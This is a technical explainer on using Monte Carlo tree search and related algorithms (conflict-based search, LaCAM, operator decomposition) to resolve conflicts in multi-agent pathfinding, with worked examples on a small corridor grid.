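# Monte Carlo tree search for resolving conflicts among many cooperating agents, and when to apply it selectively

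## Conflicts between agents and how Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses an action by simulating what could follow from it. It builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time, and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well so far. Game programs began using MCTS in 2006 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026), and ten years later it was a component of AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol. A Go program picks one move for one player, but the controller of an automated warehouse may have to pick moves for hundreds of robots at once. Agents have a conflict when their planned moves cannot all take place, as when two robots would enter the same cell. MCTS can look for a combination of moves that avoids the conflict, but it needs far more computation than a fixed rule does, which is the reason to consider running it only for some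 agents or only at some moments.

### The pathfinding problem

Most experiments on the subject use multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), the problem of moving a set of agents from their starts to their goals without collisions. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version. The map is a graph, usually a grid whose free cells are the vertices and whose edges join neighbouring cells. At each time step, every agent either waits or moves to an adjacent cell. An agent's plan is its sequence of actions, and $\pi_i[x]$ denotes the cell that agent $i$ occupies after $x$ actions. A solution consists of one plan per agent and is valid only if no two plans conflict.

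Two agents have a vertex conflict when their plans put them in the same cell at the same time $x$, so that $\pi_i[x]=\pi_j[x]$. They have an edge conflict when they would swap cells in a single step, each moving into the cell that the other is leaving. Stern and colleagues call this a "swapping conflict". Some researchers also forbid an agent from entering a cell in the same step that another agent leaves it. Most search-based solvers allow such following moves, and the choice affects how much delay a conflict causes.

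In one-shot pathfinding each agent has a single goal, while in lifelong pathfinding an agent gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one, which is closer to how a warehouse works. In their survey of the field, *Where Paths Collide*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also distinguish centralised planning, in which one planner knows every agent's position and goal and chooses for all of them, from decentralised planning, in which each agent chooses for itself based on what it can observe locally.

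### A corridor with one side cell

A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and one extra cell below cell 3. Agent A starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 5. Agent B starts in cell 5 and must reach cell 1. Each would need four steps if it were alone. With both in the corridor, they can reach their goals as follows.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
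| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 3 | side | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A steps aside and takes six steps, while B waits once and takes five. No plan does better, because one agent has to use the side cell, which makes its trip at least six steps long. That agent cannot reach the side cell before step 3, so the other agent cannot pass through cell 3 before step 3 or finish before step 5.

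If each agent follows its own shortest path, then after one step A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, and both head for cell 3. What happens next depends on the simulator's rules. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used grid simulator in which, by default, agents that choose the same cell all stay where they are. A and B therefore keep trying to enter cell 3 and never move, which is a deadlock. The simulator also has an option that lets one of the agents in, but they would still get stuck. Once A is in cell 3, it needs to move to cell 4 while B needs to move to cell 3, which is an edge conflict, so neither can move. Neither agent backs away or turns into the side cell, because those moves are not on its shortest path.

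Occasional random moves can resolve some of these conflicts, but they help less when there are more agents. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Pitanov, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) tested agents that replanned a shortest path at every step, treated the other agents as obstacles, and took a random action when their last two actions had brought them no closer to their goals. The maps were 100 small grids chosen because the agents' individual paths crossed so much. With four agents, 84% reached their goals within 64 steps. With sixteen, 40% did, and there was no map on which all sixteen reached their goals.

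How much a conflict matters can be put as a number. The cost of conflict is the total cost of the collision-free solution minus the sum of the shortest paths that the agents would take alone:

$$\text{cost of conflict} = \text{cost(joint solution)} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{cost(shortest path of agent } i)$$

In the corridor, the cost of conflict is 11 − 8 = 3, with two steps from A's detour and one from B's wait. This figure depends on a rule that lets an agent enter a cell as another leaves it. B enters cell 3 just as A leaves it for the side cell, and A later returns just as B moves on. If these following moves were forbidden, A would need eight steps and B six, and the cost of conflict would double to 6.

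Skrynnik, Yakovleva and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure, which they called "hardness", in *Hybrid Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* to sort test problems. Randomly generated problems with four agents on an 8×8 grid had an average hardness of 0.0. To get problems that demanded cooperation, they had to generate 10,000 and keep the hardest hundred, which averaged 6.07. Random placement on maps like these therefore seldom produces a conflict that adds steps, which is the first reason to think that a computationally heavy search at every step might be wasteful. However, agents may still have to coordinate when hardness is zero. Two agents may each have several equally short paths, only some of which are compatible, so a compatible pair still has to be chosen even though it adds no steps.

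### Joint actions and a shared reward

To search for a joint solution, a program needs a model of what happens when all the agents act together. In 1996 Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described the multiagent Markov decision process as a general framework for such problems. Pitanov and colleagues write it for pathfinding as a tuple $\langle S, U, T, r, n, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, and a state records where every agent is. $U = U_1 \times \dots \times U_n$ is the set of joint actions for the $n$ agents, each joint action consisting of one action for every agent, all carried out in the same step. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,u)$ gives the probability that joint action $u$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; the simulator's rule about contested cells belongs in it. The reward $r(s,u)$ is a single number that all the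 agents share. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner's aim is a high expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Each of the two agents in the corridor has at most five actions (moving in one of four directions or waiting), so together they have at most 25 joint actions. This number grows exponentially with the number of agents, and *NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor scaling of MCTS in cooperative problems to this growth.

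A simple shared reward, which the POGEMA simulator supports, is the number of goals reached in the current step divided by the number of agents. With two agents in the corridor, each arrival is worth ½. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution in the table is worth ½·0.9⁴ + ½·0.9⁵ ≈ 0.62, because B arrives on the fifth step and A on the sixth. Standing face to face forever is worth 0. The mirror-image solution, in which B steps aside and A waits, is also worth 0.62, because the shared reward doesn't depend on which agent makes the detour. A planner that chooses for both agents can take either solution, but two agents that choose separately might each wait for the other to yield, or both try to yield at once.

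### The four phases

MCTS repeats four phases (selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation) until its time or simulation budget runs out. Each node of the tree is a state, and each edge out of it is an action. When a single tree covers all the agents, the edges are joint actions. At each node, the program stores the node's visit count $N$ and, for each action $a$, a visit count $N_a$ and a running total of returns $W_a$.

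Suppose the simulator has let A into cell 3 while B stayed in cell 4, and the program must now choose the next joint action. This state is the root of the tree. A can go left, right or down, or wait, and B can go left or right, or wait. That makes twelve joint actions, four of which would leave both agents where they are. The program tries each joint action once in the first twelve cycles. Suppose only the simulation that began with "A down, B left" got an agent to its goal. B arrived on the fifth step, for a return of ½·0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33. The other eleven simulations returned 0.

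*Selection.* In the thirteenth cycle the program descends from the root, choosing at each node the action with the highest score. The usual score is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), in *Beyond Games*, a review of applications outside games, give the rule as

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \; \frac{W_a}{N_a} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

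The first term is the average return of action $a$ so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, weighted by the constant $c$. The bonus shrinks as the program tries $a$ more often and grows slowly while it tries other actions, since $N$ increases with every visit to the node. With $c = 1$, "A down, B left" scores 0.33 + √(ln 12) ≈ 1.90, and every other joint action scores 1.58. The program therefore chooses "A down, B left", which leads to the node where A is in the side cell and B is in cell 3.

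In the *expansion* step, the program adds a child to that node for one of its untried actions. In this example, the action is "A up, B left", which puts A back in cell 3 and B in cell 2.

In the *simulation* step, the program continues from the new node using a fast rule, in the simplest case random moves, until both agents reach their goals or it hits a step limit. This continuation is called a rollout. Suppose B reaches its goal on the third step after the root and A, after some wasted moves, on the sixth. The return is then ½·0.9² + ½·0.9⁵ ≈ 0.70.

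*Backpropagation.* The program goes back up the path it took, raising the visit counts and adding the return to the totals. At the root, "A down, B left" now has two visits and an average of about 0.51. Its score has dropped to 0.51 + √(ln 13 / 2) ≈ 1.65 because the second visit shrank its bonus, while the scores of the other joint actions have risen to 1.60. The program therefore selects it again in the fourteenth cycle, by a narrow margin. In the fifteenth, the program selects a different joint action whatever the fourteenth returns, because even the best possible result, 0.77, would bring the score only to 1.54, against 1.62 for the rest.

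The search keeps returning to actions that have looked bad, but less and less often. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, which treats every node as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between testing machines and using the best one found so far. In a tree, the payouts drift because the choices made further down improve as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, despite this drift, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows, provided the problem has a finite horizon. This long-run result does not guarantee that a few hundred simulations will be enough for a crowded map.

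When the budget runs out, the program carries out the root action with the most visits, observes the new state and searches again. Kocsis and Szepesvári originally returned the action with the highest average. Plaat explains that visit counts are safer because a high average may come from a few lucky simulations, whereas an action gets many visits only if its average stays high.

The constant $c$ needs tuning, and its best value depends on the budget. Plaat reports experiments on simplifying large polynomials in which the best results came at a $c$ of about 0.4 with 300 node expansions, and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000. When the budget is small, it is better to concentrate on options that already look good. The scale of the rewards also matters because the bonus is added to an average return, so Pitanov and colleagues divide the team's reward by the number of agents.

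The corridor example also makes the simulation phase look more effective than it usually is. Random moves find a goal fairly often in six cells, but as Pitanov and colleagues point out, they rarely do so within a reasonable number of steps on a larger grid. Nearly every rollout then returns 0, so the averages are almost identical and only the exploration bonus guides the search.

### Adding a learned policy

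One remedy is to replace blind sampling with learned estimates. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, uses a neural network with two outputs: a policy, which assigns a probability to each action, and an estimate of the state's value. The value estimate takes the place of the rollout. The policy enters the selection rule, which becomes PUCT ("predictor plus UCT"). In the form that Kemmerling and colleagues give, it is

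$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \; Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the average value found so far, the same quantity as $W_a/N_a$. $P_a$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ before any search, and the bonus is proportional to it. Like the square root in UCT, the fraction falls as the program visits $a$ and grows as it visits the alternatives. UCT gives every untried action an unlimited bonus, so the program must try all the actions at a node before it can compare any. PUCT's bonus for an untried action is finite, so the program may never visit one with a very low probability, which is important when there are many actions.

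With several agents, the probability has to cover a joint action. *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probabilities that the policy gives to the individual agents' actions. The corridor example shows a weakness of this method. Suppose a policy trained to head for goals gives A a probability of 0.75 for moving right and 0.15 for moving down, and gives B 0.8 for moving left. The joint action "A right, B left", which is the edge conflict, then gets 0.60, while "A down, B left", which resolves it, gets 0.12. As long as both have an average value of zero, the search keeps choosing the blocked move until it has visited it four or five times, since 0.60/(1+4) = 0.12. This wastes few of the 250 simulations in a search. If the policy had given moving down a probability of only 0.01, the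 search would need about 75 visits, which is a considerable waste. A policy that has learned only to reach goals is therefore least helpful where the agents conflict, and the search has to correct it there.

### Measures of success

Researchers test planners over episodes, each of which ends when every agent has reached its goal or a step limit runs out. The individual success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals in time, and the cooperative success rate is the share of episodes in which all of them do. The two rates can differ widely. In tests by Pitanov and colleagues, sixteen replanning agents had an individual success rate of 0.40 and a cooperative success rate of 0. If two of sixteen agents block each other permanently and the rest arrive, the individual rate is 0.875, but the episode counts as a cooperative failure.

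Two further measures describe the quality of a solution. The sum of costs is the total number of steps the agents need to reach their goals, and the makespan is the number of steps until the last agent arrives. The corridor solution has a sum of costs of 11 and a makespan of 6. Neither measure is meaningful if an agent never arrives, so averaging over solved problems alone can favour a planner that solves only the easy ones. The benchmark that Skrynnik and colleagues built around POGEMA avoids this by giving unsolved problems a score of zero.

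In lifelong pathfinding, agents never finish, so the usual measure is throughput, the number of goals that all agents together reach per time step. A team that reaches 256 goals in an episode of 512 steps has a throughput of 0.5. Throughput reflects a deadlock only indirectly, through the goals that the blocked agents fail to reach. In lifelong tests by Skrynnik and colleagues, throughput varied widely between random maps with the same obstacle density, because some maps had a single narrow passage between two halves, where agents travelling in opposite directions blocked one another.

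## The branching factor of joint actions

The branching factor of a node is the number of choices that lead out of it. If each of $n$ agents has $d$ actions, a node has $d^n$ joint actions, because any action of one agent can go with any combination of the others' actions. On a grid $d$ is five, so every extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, give the example of twenty agents, which have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions in a single time step. Generating them all at a million per second would take three years.

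### What a thousand simulations can learn

As in the corridor, UCT has to try every joint action at a node once before it can use its formula to choose among them. The table shows how much 1,000 iterations can cover when each agent has five actions.

| Agents | Joint actions at the root | Iterations per joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.0026 |
| 16 | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.0000000066 |

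With two agents the budget is ample. With four, the search spends 625 iterations trying each joint action once, and most of the other 375 retrying those that did best the first time. This happens because, with $c = 1$, a second visit lowers an action's exploration bonus by about 0.75. The action then gets a third visit soon only if its average return exceeds its rivals' by more than that, and the best possible return in the corridor was 0.77. The search therefore ends with hundreds of joint actions tied on two visits, so playing the most visited action hardly narrows the choice. A smaller $c$ would concentrate the 375 iterations on fewer actions, at the risk of favouring one that merely had a lucky rollout.

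With eight agents, the program tries one joint action in 391, and with sixteen, one in 150 million. It never uses the formula at the root, and its tree never grows past the first level. It visits each joint action it tries only once, so it can only play the one whose rollout went best.

The usefulness of such a sample depends on how many agents the conflict involves. Suppose that only two of the eight agents are in conflict, and that one of their 25 pairs of moves resolves it. About 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen joint actions then contain the right pair, and the average of those 40 returns would be good evidence for it. UCT doesn't compute that average because it keeps a separate record for each joint action. Choosing the agents' actions one after another, or splitting the team's value into parts, can make use of this evidence. If all eight agents have to make one particular move each, the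 chance that the sample contains the right combination is about 0.26%.

### Depth, legal moves and hardness

A large branching factor is a different problem from a deep tree. One agent planning sixteen steps ahead, with five choices at each step, has 5¹⁶ possible sequences of actions, the same as the number of joint actions sixteen agents have in one step. But the single agent's search can drop a bad first move, and everything below it, after comparing five options. When sixteen agents choose at once, the search has no such intermediate points at which to drop anything. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) gives the example of one agent on a grid whose path to the goal is eight steps long. With four neighbours per cell there are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of that length, but an ordinary search guided by distance generates only 22 nodes.

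$d^n$ is also only an upper limit on the number of legal joint moves. When A is in cell 3 of the corridor and B is in cell 4, the limit is 25. The walls reduce it to twelve, and three of those would put both agents in the same cell or make them swap, which leaves nine. Crowding can cut the number much further. Four agents that fill a 2×2 grid have only three legal joint moves out of 625, because they must all stay put or all rotate in the same direction. Even a small set of legal moves may be hard to find. Sharon and colleagues point out that picking them out of the $d^n$ combinations is itself a constraint satisfaction problem.

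A problem with few legal joint moves can still be hard to solve. In *Monte-Carlo Fork Search for Cooperative Path-Finding* (2013), Bouzy tested a search program on 4×4 grids in which every agent had to reach a given cell. With fifteen agents and one empty cell, there were 3,815 joint moves, and the program took 20 minutes. With sixteen agents and no empty cell, there were only 951, but the program took four hours with the same settings. Some of the extra time may have been spent resolving collisions within each simulation, so the running times are an imperfect measure of how hard each problem was to search.

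Complexity theory gives firmer evidence that hardness and branching are separate. *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (Ma, 2026) collects the known results. On an undirected graph, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any valid solution exists. Finding a solution with the smallest makespan or sum of costs is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. The exponential growth of the state space, to which Sharon and colleagues attribute this hardness, can't be the whole explanation, because deciding whether a solution exists involves the same states and joint actions. If the agents are interchangeable, so that any agent may take any goal, finding the smallest makespan takes polynomial time. Ma proved that finding the smallest sum of costs for such agents is NP-hard if they stay on their goals, whereas it takes polynomial time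 if they disappear on arrival.

Programs also handle far more agents in practice than the table suggests, because they don't try every joint action. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026) report in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* that current algorithms find optimal solutions for the low hundreds of agents and suboptimal ones for thousands.

### Searching without listing the joint actions

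Bouzy's Monte-Carlo Fork Search was an early attempt to free Monte Carlo search from the branching factor. His diagnosis was that MCTS gets stuck near the root when there are many actions, because it prefers an untried action to a return visit. Congestion, meanwhile, may arise anywhere along the route. His program therefore stores every state of each simulation in the tree, not just the first new one, and starts the next simulation from whichever stored node looks most promising. It forks at the node that minimises

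$$l_{\min} + \text{depth} - C\sqrt{\frac{v \,\log m}{1+f}}$$

Here $l_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest continuation found from the node to the goal, and depth is the number of steps from the start to the node. Their sum is the length of the shortest plan found through that node. The last term is an exploration bonus that grows with $v$, the variance in length of the plans through the node, and shrinks with $f$, the number of times out of $m$ simulations that the program has forked there.

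In Bouzy's illustration, the first simulation reaches the goal in twelve steps. The second forks at the start and the third after two steps, and both find longer plans. The fourth forks after four steps and reaches the goal in five more, for a total of nine. The fifth forks after six steps and reduces the total to eight. In each simulation, the program gives each agent a preferred next cell rather than listing the joint actions. Where two preferences clash, it picks at random which agent has priority. If it can't settle the clashes after a number of tries, it allows moves that are not on a shortest path.

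This worked, but slowly. On 25×25 grids with 100 agents and a fifth of the cells blocked, the nested version, which replaces single simulations with whole searches, found plans of 43 or 44 steps in about six hours per problem. No plan can be shorter than the longest individual path, which was between 40 and 43 steps. Bouzy also reports solving a 200×200 grid with 400 agents, with a plan as short as the longest individual path. This took one simulation because the agents were so thinly spread that the rule for settling clashes was enough without further search. By contrast, a small puzzle called "loopchain", with at most seven agents, took twelve hours, and the resulting plan was still two steps longer than the best one Bouzy had found by hand.

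The same puzzle appears in the tests of *LaCAM* (Okumura, 2022), a much faster method that searches over configurations, meaning the positions of all the agents. When LaCAM visits a configuration, it creates a single successor, using a quick rule that moves all agents one step towards their goals. If it returns to that configuration, it adds a constraint, for example that agent 1 must go to a particular cell, and uses the rule to produce another successor that satisfies it. Repeated visits would eventually generate every legal joint move, so LaCAM will find a solution if there is one, but it usually needs only a tiny fraction of those moves. It solved every test problem with 400 agents on a 32×32 grid with 20% obstacles, in a median time of one second. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts the method to automated guided vehicles.

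LaCAM finds plans quickly, but they can be far from optimal. On loopchain it took 34 milliseconds, but its median solution had a sum of costs of 1,752, compared with an optimum of 121. An exhaustive search took 18 seconds to find that optimum. A program can avoid the large branching factor by skipping most of the joint actions, but it may then miss the good ones.

### Branching on conflicts

Conflict-based search (CBS), introduced by Sharon and colleagues, branches on constraints rather than actions, and its constraint tree has two branches per node however many agents there are. Each node contains a list of constraints and a complete path for every agent. A constraint bans one agent from one cell or one move at one time step. Each agent's path is the shortest that obeys its own constraints, ignoring the other agents.

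1. The root has no constraints. The program plans for each agent alone and gets two paths of four steps, for a total cost of 8.
2. It compares the paths and finds that both agents are in cell 3 at step 2.
3. It creates two child nodes. One bans A from cell 3 at step 2 and the other bans B. The program replans only for the banned agent, which now waits for one step, so each child costs 9.
4. It takes the cheapest node that it has not yet examined. If the paths there are free of conflicts, it returns them. Otherwise it splits that node in the same way.

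Both children still contain a conflict, because the agent that waited now meets the other head-on and they would swap cells. Splitting these two nodes gives four that cost 10, all with conflicts, and splitting those gives eight that cost 11. Two of the eight have no conflicts. They are mirror-image solutions in which either A or B steps aside. Three constraints are enough to make A step aside: B may not be in cell 3 at step 2, A may not move from cell 3 to cell 4 right after step 2, and A may not be in cell 3 at step 3. Under these constraints, A's shortest paths take six steps. Among equally short paths, the program chooses one that runs into fewer agents, which here is the path through the side cell. The whole tree has fifteen nodes. A tree of joint actions for the same problem has up to twelve branches at a node and must go six levels deep.

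Any solution the program returns is optimal. Two agents can't both be in the contested cell at the same time, so every valid solution satisfies at least one of the two bans and can still be found under at least one child. A ban never shortens a path, so a node's cost never exceeds that of the valid solutions below it. Since the program examines nodes in order of cost, the first conflict-free node it reaches must be a lowest-cost solution. If there is no solution, the program may never stop. For example, the corridor's constraint tree would grow for ever without the side cell.

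The CBS tree grows with the number of conflicts. Suppose ten pairs of agents are in separate parts of a map, and each pair is due to cross at a single cell, where one of the two must wait a step. Each split settles one crossing and adds 1 to the cost, so CBS has to examine all 1,023 nodes with fewer than ten settled crossings before it reaches a solution. That is very few compared with the 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions that twenty agents have in one step, but an eleventh pair would double the number of nodes. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (Lee, Motes and colleagues, 2025) reviews later versions that reduce this growth. One adds an amount to each node's cost for its remaining conflicts and runs up to 50 times faster.

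The shape of the map also affects which algorithm expands fewer states. Sharon and colleagues compare CBS with A*, a standard best-first search, run over the joint positions of two agents. In their first example, each agent can choose among $m$ equally short routes, all of which pass through one shared cell. A* expands $m^2 + 3$ joint states because it combines every route of one agent with every route of the other, whereas CBS expands $2m + 14$ single-agent states. For $m = 100$, A* expands 10,003 states and CBS expands 214. Their second example is an open area where each agent has four shortest paths and all sixteen combinations collide. CBS has to rule these out one conflict at a time and expands 54 states, while A* expands eight.

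Even two agents can therefore be difficult for CBS. *Revisiting the Complexity Analysis of Conflict-Based Search* (Gordon, Filmus and Salzman, 2021) gives an example in which two agents have to swap places. It bounds the size of the tree by about $2^{kM}$, where $k$ is the number of agents and $M$ is the largest number of cell-time pairs that an agent could pass through on its way to the goal. This puts the number of agents back in the exponent, but only for the worst case, in which CBS has to impose nearly every possible ban. Gordon and colleagues note that many problems on which CBS fails look much like problems it solves easily. Four years later, Lee and colleagues still wrote that the difficulty of a given problem is hard to measure.

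### Random sampling of the constraint tree

In the example of the ten crossings, CBS examines 1,023 nodes because it has to rule out every better solution. A program that picked one of the two children at random each time would reach an optimal solution after ten choices, since it doesn't matter which agent waits. In the corridor example, a random descent has only a one in four chance of reaching one of the two optimal solutions after three choices, and otherwise continues to deeper nodes.

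*Goal Distribution in Conflict-Based Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, a 2025 workshop paper by Simpson, Pendurkar and Sharon, was the first to measure how often such descents succeed on realistic maps. They used twelve standard maps at three densities, from 50 agents on the sparse maps to as many as 500 on the dense ones. For each of the 36 combinations, they ran 10,000 random rollouts, with new starts and goals each time. A rollout succeeded if it reached a conflict-free node. It failed if the constraints left some agent without a path or it ran for more than 600 seconds.

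More than 90% of rollouts succeeded on each of the twelve sparse maps, where conflicts are few, and on ten of the twelve medium-density maps and four of the twelve dense ones. In ordinary MCTS, random moves seldom reach a goal on a large grid. These rollouts succeed more often because every node of the constraint tree already contains a full path to the goal for each agent, so the random choices only decide which agent gives way. Conflicts are hardest to resolve on the dense maps, and on five of them more than 90% of rollouts failed. On one map of small rooms, 96% ended in dead ends and nearly all the rest ran out of time.

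Simpson and colleagues also ask how many rollouts a user needs to get a good solution. If a single rollout has probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that $N$ independent rollouts all miss is $(1-q)^N$. To succeed with probability $p$, the user therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

For one map at medium density, they estimate $q$ from a log-normal curve fitted to rollout costs. They conclude that 93 rollouts give a 99% chance of a solution within 11% of the optimum, which implies that about one rollout in twenty is that good. But the curve describes rollouts on thousands of different problems, whereas a user would run all 93 on the same one. If that problem is hard, the rollouts are all likely to be bad, and the true chance of success is below 99%.

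They used the idea to build a solver, Monte Carlo CBS, which runs 96 rollouts in parallel and keeps the best. A version with improved path planning did better than EECBS+, a strong solver from the CBS family, in 16 of the 36 scenarios, mainly the sparse ones. They report the running time of only one rollout, either the fastest or the one with the best solution, so the figure leaves out the other 95. LaCAM*, a successor of Okumura's algorithm that keeps improving its first solution, beat both solvers in most cases.

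Each rollout in Monte Carlo CBS starts at the root without using the results of earlier ones, so the method is not yet a tree search in the sense of MCTS. Simpson and colleagues suggest adding techniques like AlphaGo's. Each node has two children even with hundreds of agents, so UCT could start comparing them after two tries. It would still need some rollouts to succeed, and almost none did on the densest maps of rooms and mazes.

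## Choosing one agent's action at a time

MCTS can search over actions with few branches at each node if the program chooses one agent's action at a time. The first level below a state contains agent 1's options, the second level contains agent 2's, and so on. The program simulates the joint action only after every agent has an action, then starts again with agent 1 in the new state.

Suppose again that A is in cell 3 of the corridor and B is in cell 4. In the ordinary tree, the root has twelve children, one for each joint action. In the sequential tree, it has four, because A can go left, right or down, or wait. Each of these has three children for B's options. The node "A down" records what A will do, but neither agent has moved yet. Both move at the second level, for example at "A down, B left".

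With $n$ agents that have $d$ actions each, a node now has $d$ children, but all $d^n$ joint actions are still there, $n$ levels down. The tree for one time step is even slightly larger than before, because it also contains the unfinished combinations:

$$d + d^2 + \dots + d^n = \frac{d\,(d^n-1)}{d-1}$$

For eight agents with five actions each, this comes to 488,280 nodes, compared with 390,625 joint actions. However, the search can compare five averages to shift away from one of the first agent's actions, and therefore from the 78,125 joint actions that include it.

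### Operator decomposition

*Finding Optimal Solutions to Cooperative Pathfinding Problems* (Standley, 2010) introduced the idea for A* search and called it "operator decomposition". On Standley's grids, agents could also move diagonally, so each had nine options. Expanding a state with five agents could therefore add about 59,000 successors to the search list. With operator decomposition, each expansion adds at most nine.

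A* ranks each node by the cost so far plus the sum of the agents' remaining shortest distances. If the first agent steps away from its goal, this total rises by two. The decomposed version of A* doesn't expand that node while nodes with lower totals remain, so it may never generate the thousands of joint moves below it. Ordinary A* generates them all as soon as it expands the state. If the estimate of the remaining cost is perfect, finding a solution of $t$ steps for $n$ agents takes ordinary A* about $9^n t$ nodes and the decomposed version at most $9nt$. For five agents and twenty steps, that is about 1.2 million nodes against 900.

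Real estimates ignore conflicts, so the actual saving is smaller. Standley combined operator decomposition with separate planning for non-conflicting groups of agents, and tested it on 10,000 random problems with 2 to 60 agents. It found an optimal solution in under a second for 90% of them. The running time still grew exponentially, roughly tripling with each agent added to the largest group. Twelve years later, Okumura compared LaCAM with other solvers, including a greedy version of operator decomposition. The greedy version solved all six small puzzles, including loopchain in 5.9 seconds, but the solvers compared with LaCAM mostly failed on the problems with 400 agents.

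Ruling out moves too early can lose a solution. Suppose A is in the side cell of the corridor, B is in cell 3, and A chooses first. The solution is for A to go up while B goes left. The program loses this solution if it forbids A to enter cell 3 because B is still there. Standley's rule avoids this by checking a new move only against the moves already chosen for other agents. A may therefore choose "up", after which B may no longer wait or go down.

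### Shared averages

A* can put a lower bound on the cost of an unfinished combination of actions. MCTS can only average its simulations, but the sequential tree helps by pooling them. Every simulation that begins with "A down" counts towards that node's average, whatever B does next.

This helps in the earlier example of eight agents with only two in conflict. In a sequential tree where these two choose first, the pair of moves that resolves the conflict has its own node at the second level. That node gets about 40 of 1,000 visits even if the search spreads its simulations evenly, whereas ordinary UCT never averages the results for that pair.

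Pooling can also mislead the search. Suppose one of A's actions is worth 1 if B gives a particular reply and 0 if B gives any of four others, while another is worth 0.3 whatever B does. At first the better action averages only 0.2, so the search prefers the safer one until it has tried the better one often enough to find B's right reply. Actions that work only in combination are common when agents have to make way for each other.

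Evidence from board games suggests that splitting moves helps more often than it hurts. In *Split Moves for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2021) divided moves into parts, such as picking up a chess piece and then choosing where to put it. They played split programs against ordinary MCTS in twelve games, and the better split programs won more than 70% of the time in about half of them. Part of the advantage was speed, because short lists of options are quicker to generate. But splitting the tree also helped on average when both programs could process the same number of positions. It consistently hurt performance in some games, such as The Mill Game.

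One of their variants split moves only while adding new nodes, then went back to a separate average for each full move. With ordinary simulations, it did no better than ordinary MCTS overall and helped only in Breakthru, a game with a very large branching factor. The pooled averages therefore seem to matter more than the shorter lists of children. However, the moves being split belong to one player facing an opponent, so the result applies to a team of agents only by analogy.

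Choosing one agent's action at a time reduces the branching factor but makes the tree deeper. *HEHA* (2025), a method for robot exploration, plans the robots' next actions one by one and needs more search iterations as a result. In MCTS, each iteration usually adds one node. With eight agents, 1,000 iterations spread evenly would fill the first four levels and part of the fifth, so the tree would contain no complete joint action. In the simplest version by Kowalski and colleagues, the program then picks the missing parts of the move at random. Another version adds the whole move to the tree at once, but its results were about the same.

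Random moves are a poor guess at what the remaining agents will do. LaCAM's constraints also fix one agent's next cell per level, but its quick rule then chooses sensible moves for all the other agents, so the program gets a complete joint action at any depth. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (Okumura, 2026) applies this to teams that push boxes onto targets, and its method solves problems with tens of agents and boxes within seconds. *LSRP* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that move at different speeds, where only the agents that have just finished a move need a new action, and tests it with up to 1,000 agents. Neither method averages simulations as MCTS does, but an MCTS program could complete its joint actions with the same kind of rule.

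### The order of the agents

In principle, the order in which the agents choose does not affect what the search can find. Standley's algorithm is optimal for any order because every joint action is still in the tree. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) likewise proves that when learned policies choose for one agent after another, the best achievable throughput does not depend on the order.

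The order in which agents choose matters when the simulation budget is limited. In the example with eight agents, the two agents in conflict chose first. If they choose last, their 25 pairs of moves appear separately below each of the 15,625 combinations of the other six agents' moves, and 1,000 simulations are again far too few. Order also affected learned policies in *AOAD-MAT*'s (2025) experiments, where reversing the agents' numbering consistently gave better results than ascending order, and an order predicted by the model itself did better still.

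Few methods order the agents by looking for conflicts. LaCAM begins with the agents that have the farthest to go. Later it gives priority to agents that are not at their goals, starting with those that have been away longest.

### Settling each choice before the next

A method that needs less computation skips the tree and chooses the agents' actions one at a time. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a base policy, which can be any simple rule. The program simulates each action of agent 1, assuming that the other agents, and agent 1 afterward, follow the base policy, and keeps the best one. It then does the same for agent 2, with agent 1's new action fixed, and so on. For sixteen agents with five actions each, it compares 80 options instead of 150 billion. Bertsekas proved that the resulting policy performs at least as well on average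 as the base policy.

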